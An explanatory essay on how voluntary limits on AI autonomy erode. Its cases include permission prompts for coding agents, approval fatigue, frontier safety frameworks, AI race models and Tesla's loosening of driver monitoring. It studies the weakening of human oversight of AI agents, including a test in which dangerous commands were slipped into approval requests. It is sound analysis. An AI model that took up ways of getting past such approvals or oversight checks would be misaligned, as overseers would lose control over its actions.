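# Why self-imposed limits on AI autonomy erode, and what makes some hold

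## What a self-imposed limit on AI autonomy is

Until the summer of 2026, Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, asked its user for approval before every file change and every command, unless the user had switched the requests off. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) described that default as "purposefully conservative". On August 14, the company replaced it with an automated check for new sessions on its individual and team plans. It had announced the change a week earlier in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

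A self-imposed limit on AI autonomy is a restriction on what a system may do unsupervised, or on how people may use it, that its maker adopts without being legally required to. Some limits apply to the user, as when a car company sells a system that steers but tells the driver to keep watching the road. Others apply to the software, such as a rule that an agent must get a person's approval before it spends money or deletes files. Still others apply to the company itself, which may promise to keep its technology out of a certain use, or not to release a dangerous model until protections are ready.

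How a limit fails depends partly on whose conduct it governs. Drivers can stop watching the road even though the manufacturer's rule hasn't changed, and a user can approve every request without reading it. A company's promise about its own conduct doesn't depend on users to follow it, but the company can rewrite it, and outsiders may find out late or never.

### Autonomy and capability

A self-imposed limit assumes that a company can choose how much autonomy to allow. Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is separate from capability, though people often talk as if one rises with the other. By autonomy they mean the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. A capable agent is one that does well on performance tests. So a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each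 action, while a simple one that runs calculations in the background all day, unwatched, has high autonomy.

They illustrate this with an imaginary agent whose model, tools and task (a research report on generative AI in the United States) stay fixed while only the user's role varies.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request, may suggest steps | Plan and direct everything |
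| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning, works on its own tasks in parallel | Edit the plan, take over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work, comes back for advice and preferences | Pause the agent and ask for changes, though perhaps not take over |
| 4 | Approver | Stops only when blocked or before a consequential action | Approve, refuse, supply passwords |
| 5 | Observer | Runs alone to the end | Read the logs, press an emergency off-switch |

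Products on the market seem to bear this out. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) placed 30 prominent agents on this scale, based on public documents rather than its own tests. Nearly all of the agents rely on three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini). Yet the leading chat assistants were at levels 1 to 3, while browser agents, which click through websites for the user, were mostly at levels 4 to 5. ChatGPT Agent needs approval before it completes a purchase, while Perplexity's browser Comet goes ahead once given a task. If capability fixed autonomy, products that share models should have more similar levels of autonomy.

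Capability still limits the autonomy an agent is given, because sensible operators don't let an agent work alone on something it can't do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) builds this into a scheme with two ratings, one for what an agent can do and one for the autonomy its operator allows. The capability rating informs the permission but doesn't determine it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, notes that most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability tests, even though autonomy and capability are distinct concepts.

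When an AI system becomes more capable but its permissions stay the same, the gap between what it can do and what it is allowed to do widens, and the limit starts to seem too restrictive. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports such a gap in Claude Code. The longest 0.1 percent of uninterrupted stretches of work grew smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months, without a jump when a new model came out. Anthropic infers that its models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them. The company concedes that the length of a stretch is a rough measure, since a faster model finishes the same work sooner.

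### Cars, agents and safety frameworks

In driver assistance, a limit on autonomy can depend largely on what the manufacturer declares. Under the levels of driving automation used by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, a Level 2 system steers and controls speed while the driver remains fully responsible. A Level 4 system drives by itself within a limited area, with the people inside as passengers. The safety engineer Phil Koopman points out in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that an advanced Level 2 car may be indistinguishable in practice from a Level 4 robotaxi. It is Level 2 because the manufacturer says a human supervisor is responsible. Manufacturers have a reason to say so, because many state laws on autonomous vehicles apply only from Level 3 up. According to NHTSA, every car now on sale in the United States needs the driver's full attention, including those with Tesla's Full Self-Driving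 (Supervised), which TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) still listed as Level 2 in August. In November, Elon Musk was promoting the feature as a safety aid for the elderly, although under the fine print the 93-year-old in Tesla's advertisement still had to watch the road, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*. Manufacturers back the rule with driver monitoring, which uses sensors and alerts to check that the driver is paying attention.

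An AI agent is an AI system with tools for actions such as running code, calling outside services, and sending messages to other agents. Its limits often take the form of permission prompts, which ask a person to approve an action before the agent takes it. Developers differ in where they place these prompts. Staufer and colleagues found three command-line agents that asked before file edits and commands, and four browser agents that asked only at riskier steps such as logging in or paying. Four of the 30 agents they studied had no documented way for the user to stop them. People who click "approve" all day stop looking at what they approve. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic calls this approval fatigue and describes two ways to avoid it. A sandbox isolates the agent from anything it could damage, but takes work to set up and maintain. A setting that turns off every prompt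 takes no work, but Anthropic considers it unsafe in most situations.

The most elaborate of these limits are safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on testing their most capable models for severe risks and on what they will do if the models turn out to be dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that companies began to publish such policies voluntarily in September 2023, and that sixteen agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In the Seoul text, reproduced in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, the companies even promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below set thresholds.

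Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, describes them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, the company must have protections Y in place, and it will delay release or development if it needs time to prepare them. His example is a model that could talk a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The company names that ability as a tripwire and tests for it, usually with easier tasks, so a model that fails them is probably well short of the ability itself. If a model reaches the tripwire, the company may release it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such help, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. If the company can't do both, it should not deploy or keep the model.

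Developers' frameworks set different limits. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's framework as halting further development at its "critical" level until safeguards meet a set standard. Under Meta's framework, the company withholds a model at "high" risk and stops development at "critical". The report calls the effectiveness of all these frameworks uncertain, because no standardized outside audits exist and companies publish little about whether they comply. California now requires large developers to publish a framework, and to publish any material modification with a justification within thirty days (Zhu, 2026, *Silent Revision*). Developers still write the commitments, so the content remains largely self-imposed even where the law requires publication.

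### Erosion and recalibration

Erosion means loosening a limit without new evidence that loosening is safe, or without meeting conditions the company set in advance. Recalibration means loosening a limit because new evidence shows it was stricter than safety required. A company will nearly always give a reason for a change, so the two can look much the same in an announcement. Four questions help tell them apart.

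1. Did the company state the conditions for loosening in advance? An if-then commitment does this by construction. A flat promise never to do something doesn't, so the company has to find its reasons at the time, when it already wants the change. Vague conditions are not much better: "adequate safeguards" leaves the company to judge its own case.

2. Is there new safety evidence? Customer complaints and a rival's product are reasons to loosen a limit, but they say nothing about safety. The evidence also has to bear on the harm that the limit was there to prevent, and it counts for more if someone other than the company gathered it.

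3. Did the company disclose the change? Zhu uses a strict test: would someone who read only the company's account of a revision learn that this commitment changed, and in which direction? The test applies to material changes, meaning edits that alter a commitment's scope, its trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company must disclose or what follows from a result. Replacing "must" with "may" is one. A justification of the kind California requires can fail this test, because a company can justify a revision as a whole without listing what it changed.

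4. Can the company reverse the change if it goes wrong? A default setting can go back with the next update. Once a developer has released a model's weights, the files that hold what the model learned, it can't recall the copies, and anyone who has one may be able to strip out the protections.

Whether a change to a limit is erosion or recalibration depends on the conditions the company set in advance and the safety evidence it has. Disclosure affects whether outsiders can check which it is, and reversibility affects how much harm a mistake would do. A company can erode a limit openly, and if it recalibrates one in silence, outsiders have no grounds to believe it. A company that loosens a limit on new evidence without meeting its own earlier condition is still eroding it, because the condition was set beforehand to keep the company from choosing its evidence afterwards.

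Some loosening is desirable, and a limit that nobody follows may protect less than a looser one that works. *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) describes drivers who post videos of themselves sleeping, gaming and watching television at the wheel, even though the rule that they must watch the road was still in force. Permission prompts can fail in the same way. When Anthropic slipped a dangerous command into the approval requests of 1,053 paid testers, 13.6 percent of them caught it, while the automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic was studying its own product, but the gap is wide.

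Neglect of a limit doesn't by itself justify dropping it, however. For cars, Koopman wants monitoring that helps drivers stay attentive and prevents the automation from running when they aren't. Whether to loosen or enforce a neglected limit seems to depend on whether anything else can provide the protection. An automated check might do so for a coding agent. A Level 2 car relies on its driver to notice the problems that the automation misses, so if the driver is asleep, there may be nothing else to catch them.

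### Commitment devices and the evidence on them

A company that expects to be tempted to break a promise can adopt a commitment device, which is an arrangement made in advance that penalizes or prevents breaking the promise later. Four kinds matter for AI: outside checks, contracts, charters and product design.

Outside checks rely on an auditor, a regulator or a legal duty. Feng and colleagues propose a check called an autonomy certificate. A third party would test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate, and the developer would have to renew the certificate whenever it changed the agent's tools or surroundings. A contract makes the limit a promise that a customer or partner can try to enforce. With a charter, the company writes its purpose into its governing documents or gives some body the power to block a change. Product design builds the limit into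 the machine, as with a car whose automation won't engage on the wrong type of road. Any of these can be too weak, but they can also be too rigid, because a company that has made its limit impossible to adjust is stuck with whatever it believed when it set the limit.

There are several kinds of evidence on how limits fare, and none can replace another. Theory can explain why a company might break a promise it made sincerely, but not how often this happens. Case records show what one company did with one limit, and people are more likely to write up the cases that went badly. Usage data covers far more behavior, though much of it comes from the companies that sell the products. Experiments can isolate a cause, usually in an artificial setting. Researchers can count the wording changes between versions of a document, which may or may not match changes in conduct. Court rulings come closest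 to testing whether a promise binds a company that no longer wants to keep it, but they cover only the disputes that someone was able to bring.

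## Theories of why voluntary limits weaken

A company can sincerely make a promise that is worth making at the time, then later prefer to break it even though it has learned nothing new. Economists call this time inconsistency. Other theories attribute the weakening of limits to rivals, habits inside an organization, or users. These theories imply different remedies, and a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another.

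### Time inconsistency

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the standard account of why governments abandon their own limits. In one of its examples, a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, so its best plan is to refuse to pay for flood protection there. But once the houses are standing, dams and levees are worth their cost. People can foresee this, so they build the houses, and the army engineers then build the dams. Patents raise the same difficulty. Once an invention exists, society does best if anyone may copy it, but a government that always allowed copying would get fewer inventions.

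The general argument needs only two periods, in each of which the government chooses a policy and people make decisions. What people do in period 1 depends partly on the policy they expect in period 2. By period 2 those decisions are in the past, so a government that picks the best policy from then on ignores how expecting that policy affected period 1. Kydland and Prescott show that choosing the best action at each moment therefore gives a worse result, by the government's own standards, than a rule fixed in advance. This holds unless expectations don't affect people's early decisions or those decisions don't affect the outcome. Even a policymaker who weighs the whole future correctly can face this problem, because there is no reason in period 2 to count an effect that has already happened.

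A company can benefit from a safety promise before it has to keep it. Suppose it promises to hold back any model it can't make safe. Cautious researchers may join, customers may sign up and legislators may leave it alone. By the time the dangerous model exists, these people have already made their decisions, so the company compares only the remaining costs and benefits of keeping the promise.

The analogy is imperfect because the people in Kydland and Prescott's model expect the reversal. If researchers and legislators also expected the company to break its promise, they would give it little credit for making one. Time inconsistency can therefore explain a broken promise that surprised them only if they were too trusting or nobody knew how much the company would have to give up to keep its promise.

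Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that everyone can see when one is broken, and they recommend making the rules slow to change. They suggest that Congress could legislate rules for economic policy that take effect only after two years. A company could delay changes to its safety policy in the same way, but it would also need something to stop it from abolishing the delay.

### Binding oneself

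The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people set up penalties for changing their own minds. His *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe a buyer who merely insists on $16,000, so the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. He would then be worse off buying at any higher price, and the seller can only accept or refuse the offer.

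A company that promises safety usually wants to reassure people, not outmaneuver them. Schelling thought such promises needed backing whenever an agreement leaves someone a reason to cheat. He counted the right to be sued among a corporation's useful privileges, because a corporation that couldn't be sued couldn't make a promise that others would rely on.

He also noted how commitments can fail. The seller of the house might find the third party and pay him to cancel the bet, so a contract holds only as long as the other party is unwilling to renegotiate. A reputation can back a promise only if outsiders can see both what was promised and what happened. A person who backs down needs an excuse, preferably a reinterpretation of the original commitment, and vague wording such as "adequate safeguards" makes reinterpretation easier.

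Some devices avoid these problems by taking the decision away from the person under pressure. Schelling mentions time locks on bank vaults, and trucks with signs warning that the driver doesn't control the alarm and lock.

### A worked illustration

The conditions for keeping a limit fit into one inequality. The numbers here are invented. Let c be the profit a firm loses to rivals by keeping its limit. If it breaks the limit and someone notices, its reputation suffers a loss d and it pays any penalty p. Let q be the chance that someone notices. A firm that cares only about expected profit keeps the limit only if

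q(d + p) ≥ c

Suppose c = 6 and d = 4. If someone is certain to notice (q = 1), then 4 + p must be at least 6, so the penalty must be at least 2. If the chance that someone notices is only half (q = 0.5), then half of 4 + p must be at least 6, so the penalty must be at least 8. Halving the chance of detection quadruples the penalty needed here because it halves the expected damage to the firm's reputation as well as the expected penalty.

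| Chance that someone notices | Smallest penalty if c = 6 | Smallest penalty if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 8 |

Reputation alone can't sustain the limit when c = 6, because the firm loses only 4 even if detection is certain. When c = 3, it can if the probability of detection, q, is at least 0.75.

A company can lower q by revising a policy silently. If it announces the change, q is 1, but a persuasive explanation may keep d small. The inequality leaves out two reasons to keep the limit. Managers may think it right to keep a promise, and the firm itself may suffer if something goes wrong. The inequality also treats c as fixed, although c depends largely on what rivals do.

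### Two kinds of competition

Competition can undermine a limit in two ways, which differ in their payoffs. The numbers below are again invented. They show one firm's payoffs, and its rival faces the same ones.

| Game | The firm's choice | Rival keeps its limit | Rival loosens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Keep | 3 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Loosen | 4 | 2 |
| Assurance game | Keep | 4 | 1 |
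| Assurance game | Loosen | 3 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each firm does better by loosening its limit, whatever the other does. Both loosen and get 2, although both would have got 3 by keeping their limits. In the assurance game, a firm does best to keep its limit if its rival does, so it loosens only if it expects the rival to loosen. In the inequality, c is always 1 for the prisoner's dilemma, while for the assurance game it is −1 if the rival keeps its limit and 1 if the rival loosens.

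In an assurance game, the firms need no penalty if each can show the other that it is keeping its limit. But in a prisoner's dilemma, a firm that learns its rival will keep its limit still gains by loosening its own, so the firms need enforceable promises or an outside penalty.

AI development may involve both games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts (assurance games). In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) explains that firms can sustain cooperation even in a repeated prisoner's dilemma if they are patient, the game has no fixed end, and each can see what the others do. He argues that AI development doesn't meet these conditions.

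### Models of an AI race

The best-known formal model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing.

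Suppose n teams are competing and none knows any team's capability, including its own. Let s be the teams' level of safety, e the enmity between them, and μ the importance of capability relative to risk-taking. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), unless μ is at least en, in which case the teams choose full safety. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), which rises with more teams and more enmity and falls when capability matters more relative to risk-taking.

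Information can also make the race more dangerous. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give no chance of disaster if neither team knows either team's capability. The chance is 33 percent if each knows only its own capability and 42 percent if each knows both. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to skimp on safety. But knowing both capabilities can be safer than knowing only one's own in some cases, such as when enmity is low and capability matters little.

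*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) models three labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Faster research helps a lab reach the end of the period sooner and improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. A one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. But faster research also leaves less time to learn how to make the models safe, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

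| Scenario | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three labs race, with 5% for safety | 50% | 75% |
| All three race, with a mandated 25% for safety | 75% | 53.6% |
| One lab slows to the coordinated pace | 0.06% at that lab, 35% at its rivals | 57% |
| Labs coordinate, but may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| Labs coordinate without a deadline | 0.06% | 6% |

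The mandated safety share helps less than one might expect because the labs respond by taking computing power from customers to race harder. If the labs both coordinate and devote 25 percent to safety, the risk falls to 4.1 percent. Gan uses the comparison to assess the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026 that covers safety controls and audits but not speed.

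The labs race because a lab loses much more by delaying alone than by delaying together with the others. Under a common rule, the labs accept another month of delay if it cuts the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, just enough to offset the loss from waiting. A racing lab needs a cut of about 8.3 points. It counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, which triples the required cut from 0.25 to 0.75 points. The other 7.5 points come from its worse odds of winning the prize if it waits. This is the familiar industry objection that a lab which slows down loses its lead, and Gan cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as one of its sources.

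The 75 percent risk is an input to the model. Gan takes it and an 18-month takeoff from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then sets the importance of a head start so that racing labs use half their computing power for capability research. When he starts from 25 percent instead, coordination lowers the risk to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points rather than 69. The 6 percent risk also depends on labs accepting a takeoff of 69 months. If they will extend the takeoff by only a year, more than half of the benefit disappears.

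Both models depend heavily on the value of being first. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take full precautions when there is no enmity between them. In Gan's model, the risk falls to 12 percent when the prize doesn't depend on speed, even though the labs still choose separately. Both models also assume that moving faster reduces safety and that no outside authority enforces restraint. Neither allows competitors to respond during the race, because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their safety level once and Gan's labs fix their research share for the whole period.

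The result changes when firms can respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If AI gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, holding back is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, either outcome is possible, much as in an assurance game. So selfish firms might keep a limit without an enforcer if they believe the danger is great enough.

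Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, which seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues. The results probably differ because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, so learning that a rival is close can only change how much risk they take. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, teams choose repeatedly and can respond when they see a rival speeding up, so a team gains less by cheating. The repeated model seems more realistic for AI companies, which revise their plans all the time.

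Experimental evidence on how people behave in such races is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also gave a larger immediate reward but raised a player's own risk of a setback. Neither preregistered prediction held up. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference, and players' attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices. In exploratory analyses, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so. Players who had fallen behind also seemed more likely to choose it, but that result was significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Copying a rival is consistent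 with both an assurance game and retaliation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so the experiment can't show which game people thought they were playing.

### Organizations that drift without deciding to

In all of these models, someone weighs the drawbacks and chooses to loosen the limit. Sociologists and safety researchers have also described limits that weakened without anyone deciding to loosen them.

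In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how engineers came to accept damage to the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets before Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The design did not allow for such damage. When it appeared, the engineers analyzed it and judged the remaining margin sufficient, and the shuttle flew again. After it returned, they came to expect the damage and judged worse damage against that new baseline. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In her account, people mostly followed their procedures, and no one decided to abandon the safety standard.

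To the people relaxing a limit, this can look like recalibration, since every safe flight seems to be new evidence. But safe flights are weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch. If every flight had carried a 1 in 50 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been about 62 percent. A company whose agent has worked for a month without approvals and broken nothing also has only weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster.

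Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, put more weight on everyday pressure. He described an organization's work as moving within three boundaries: financial failure, unbearable workload, and accidents. Managers push the work away from financial failure and staff push it away from overload, so it tends to move toward accidents. In the original caption to his diagram, reproduced in *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021), he wrote that under strong pressures behavior "will very likely migrate toward the boundary of acceptable performance". The simulation in *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* produces the same drift when the organization is under pressure to perform better. This supports the theory's logic, but a simulation built on Rasmussen's assumptions can't show how often real organizations drift this way.

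A limit may also never have governed anything. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organizations adopt many formal rules because the rules make them look legitimate, which helps them attract resources and survive. Following the rules closely might interfere with the work, so organizations "decouple" the two. They keep the official structure but let daily practice differ from it, and they rely on good faith instead of inspection. A safety framework could be decoupled in this way from its first day, and its text might even grow longer and stricter over the years, because strict wording is easy to adopt if it doesn't constrain the work.

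Decoupling is easier to allege than to demonstrate. An organization that follows its rules can publish the same documents as one that only displays them, so an outsider needs evidence of conduct. Even a gap between rule and practice does not show that the rule was for display, because Rasmussen's drift would produce the same gap, though later.

### Pressure from users

Users push against limits because they notice the time each interruption takes but not the mistakes it prevents. Suppose, with invented figures, that a permission prompt takes five seconds to answer and that one prompt in a thousand stops a mistake that would take eight hours to repair. Answering a thousand prompts would then take about 83 minutes and save eight hours of repairs, on average. But a user who answers 50 a day would wait an average of 20 working days for the first prompt that stops a mistake. Even then, a user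 who refuses the bad action doesn't see the damage it would have done.

The calculation also assumes that the user reads every prompt. Attention to anything repeated fades, which is called habituation. When this happens with prompts (approval fatigue), they interrupt the user as often as before but protect less. The maker hears complaints about interruptions and may lose customers to a product with fewer of them, which raises c, but it doesn't hear about the accidents that the prompts prevented. This pressure should fall mainly on limits that users notice, since few customers will complain about how securely a company stores its models.

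### What each theory predicts

Several of these causes can operate at once, but each would leave somewhat different traces.

| Theory | When the limit should weaken | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Time inconsistency | When the promise falls due and becomes expensive, even without a rival's move | Firms keep costly promises that nobody can check or enforce |
| Prisoner's dilemma | While rivals are still keeping their limits | Firms hold back for as long as their rivals do, without penalties |
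| Assurance game | After a rival loosens, or seems about to | Firms loosen although rivals are visibly holding back |
| Normalization of deviance | Through small exceptions, each following others that ended well | One abrupt, deliberate change |
| Drift toward the safety boundary | In practice before it weakens on paper, as budgets or deadlines tighten | Practice holds steady under heavy pressure |
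| Decoupling | Not necessarily at all, since practice ignored it from the start | Staff delay or cancel profitable work because of the rule |
| User pressure | First where it interrupts users most | Hidden limits weaken as fast as visible ones |

A company's own explanation for weakening a limit is poor evidence for any of these theories. Schelling observed that anyone retreating from a commitment needs an excuse, and rivals provide a good one whatever the real cause. The order of events is harder to misrepresent, including whether a rival moved first, whether the promise had just become expensive to keep, and whether staff or users had stopped following the rule before the company rewrote it.

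## Driver assistance: software updates, crash investigations and studies of drivers

Tesla has changed how its cars check on drivers many times since 2015, mostly through software updates. The updates are dated, so we can see what came before each one. The company's basic system, Autopilot, keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also makes turns and handles city streets. Both are Level 2 systems, which the driver must supervise at all times.

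### Steering-wheel warnings and the 2023 recall

When Autopilot arrived in October 2015, it monitored drivers' attention through the steering wheel. If the car detected no hand there for long enough, it showed a message and then sounded a chime. Some drivers found this easy to fool (AgriNews, 2023). In 2016, a driver died in Williston, Florida, when his Model S, on Autopilot, drove beneath a tractor-trailer that was crossing its path. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but can't order recalls, found that he had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip and that the car had detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. That September, Tesla added a lockout that disabled Autopilot until the driver parked if he ignored three warnings within an hour.

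In 2017, the NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to restrict their systems to the roads they were designed for, and to find a better way to monitor drivers' attention than through the steering wheel. The other five replied, but Tesla still hadn't by February 2020, when the board reported on the death of a driver in Mountain View, California, who had probably been playing a game on his phone when his Model X hit a highway barrier.

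A camera pointed at the driver's face is the obvious alternative to a wheel sensor. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that the company had rejected eye tracking because it was ineffective, but in 2021 Tesla began using the cabin camera to monitor drivers. In *New Tesla FSD Beta Update Will Allow Turning Off Steering Wheel Nags*, Dnistran (2023) reported that several users urged Musk in December 2022 to drop the steering-wheel prompt, since the camera was already monitoring them. One complained that drivers' efforts to get rid of the prompts caused almost half of all disengagements. Another suggested letting people turn the prompt off once they had driven 10,000 miles on the system. Musk agreed and promised an update for January. Bishop (2023) reported in *NHTSA looking into Tesla’s possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers* that the agency was soon looking into the plan.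 A driver who has covered 10,000 miles is probably used to the system, which may be a reason to check on that driver more.

The January update was delayed, and Tesla's next big change made Autopilot's controls stricter. NHTSA had opened an investigation in 2021 after Teslas on Autopilot repeatedly hit emergency vehicles parked on highways. It found at least 13 fatal crashes to which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently contributed. In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly every one it had sold in the United States, and conceded that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". According to the recall notice, as quoted by Teslarati, a software update would add more prominent alerts, extra checks away from highways, and eventual suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

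NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), published when the agency closed the investigation, described Tesla as an industry outlier that paired weak driver monitoring with automation people could use almost anywhere. In 59 of the 109 crashes with enough data to judge, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, so an attentive driver would usually have had time to react.

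NHTSA soon doubted the remedy and in April 2024 opened a formal query into it, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), after 20 crashes involving updated cars. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily switch that part off again. Tesla had also released updates outside the recall that seemed to address the same problems. When NHTSA tested the new software with the cabin camera covered, the warnings began no earlier than before, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

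NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, almost 99 percent, by January 2026. The query seems to still be open after more than two and a half years. The law got a remedy into the cars, but it largely left Tesla to decide what the remedy was.

### Fewer prompts, 2024 to 2026

Tesla made FSD hands-free in 2024 for cars with a cabin camera. Monitoring was strict at first. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD attention monitoring system also checks for handheld devices* (2025) describes an owner who held up an energy bar to test the camera. The car apparently misidentified the bar as a phone and suspended the system. The same year, Tesla softened a different alert, which warns drivers that FSD's cameras have poor visibility, by changing it from red to yellow and removing its chime.

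Owners also found the camera irritating. In May 2025, one complained on X that he couldn't glance at the center screen to change a song without getting a warning. Musk answered, "You're right." A few days later, Tesla relaxed the camera's warnings in version 13.2.9, Singh reported in *Tesla Confirms Reduced Driver Monitoring on FSD v13.2.9*. The release notes didn't mention the change. After owners noticed it, Ashok Elluswamy, who ran Tesla's Autopilot software, confirmed it and called it "much needed", according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla eases driver monitoring system in latest FSD update*.

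In August 2025, Musk promised a release that would reduce the need for driver attention. At the time, Tesla was also working on a message that recommended FSD to drivers who seemed drowsy, even though drowsy drivers are poor at the supervision FSD needs. Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company by email how these plans fitted with its manuals, which told FSD drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive.

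Musk told shareholders in November that Tesla would let people text and drive within a month or two, after looking "closely at the safety statistics". He didn't say which statistics, or what results would be enough. On December 4, an owner asked whether he could now text with version 14.2.1, and Musk replied: "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Rogelberg (2025), in *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text*, noted that texting at the wheel was illegal in nearly every state and that a Tesla manual forbade using handheld devices with Autopilot on. Electrek pointed out the same day that the car still gave warnings for looking at a phone, and that five "strikes" could suspend FSD.

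Version 14.3.3 came out on May 17, 2026. Its release notes, which Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.6* (2026) reproduces, list better driver monitoring only as an upcoming improvement and don't mention fewer warnings. Musk wrote the next day that "14.3.3 nags less too", in a post that EVBase (2026) reproduced. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14.3.3 driver monitoring* (2026) reports that a tester then scrolled on a phone for about 80 seconds without any alert, long enough to travel a mile and a third at 60 miles an hour. The test used the default driving style. The tester found the camera stricter in the two faster styles, where using the center screen brought a warning after about 31 seconds in one and sooner in the other. These were one person's drives, but the difference from the energy bar is large.

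| Loosening | Who wanted it | Safety evidence cited at the time | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera replaces wheel prompt (2024) | Users, then Musk | None, beyond the argument that a camera can see attention | Musk announced it in advance |
| Softer low-visibility alert (2024) | Not public | Not public; NHTSA has asked for it | NHTSA described it in a 2026 letter |
| Looser camera warnings (May 2025) | A user, then Musk | None, beyond the argument that strict warnings cause workarounds | Absent from release notes; confirmed after users noticed |
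| Texting in some traffic (December 2025) | Musk, who said people want it | None, though Musk had promised to check statistics first | A one-line reply on X |
| Fewer warnings (May 2026) | Not stated | None | Absent from release notes; Musk posted about it a day later |

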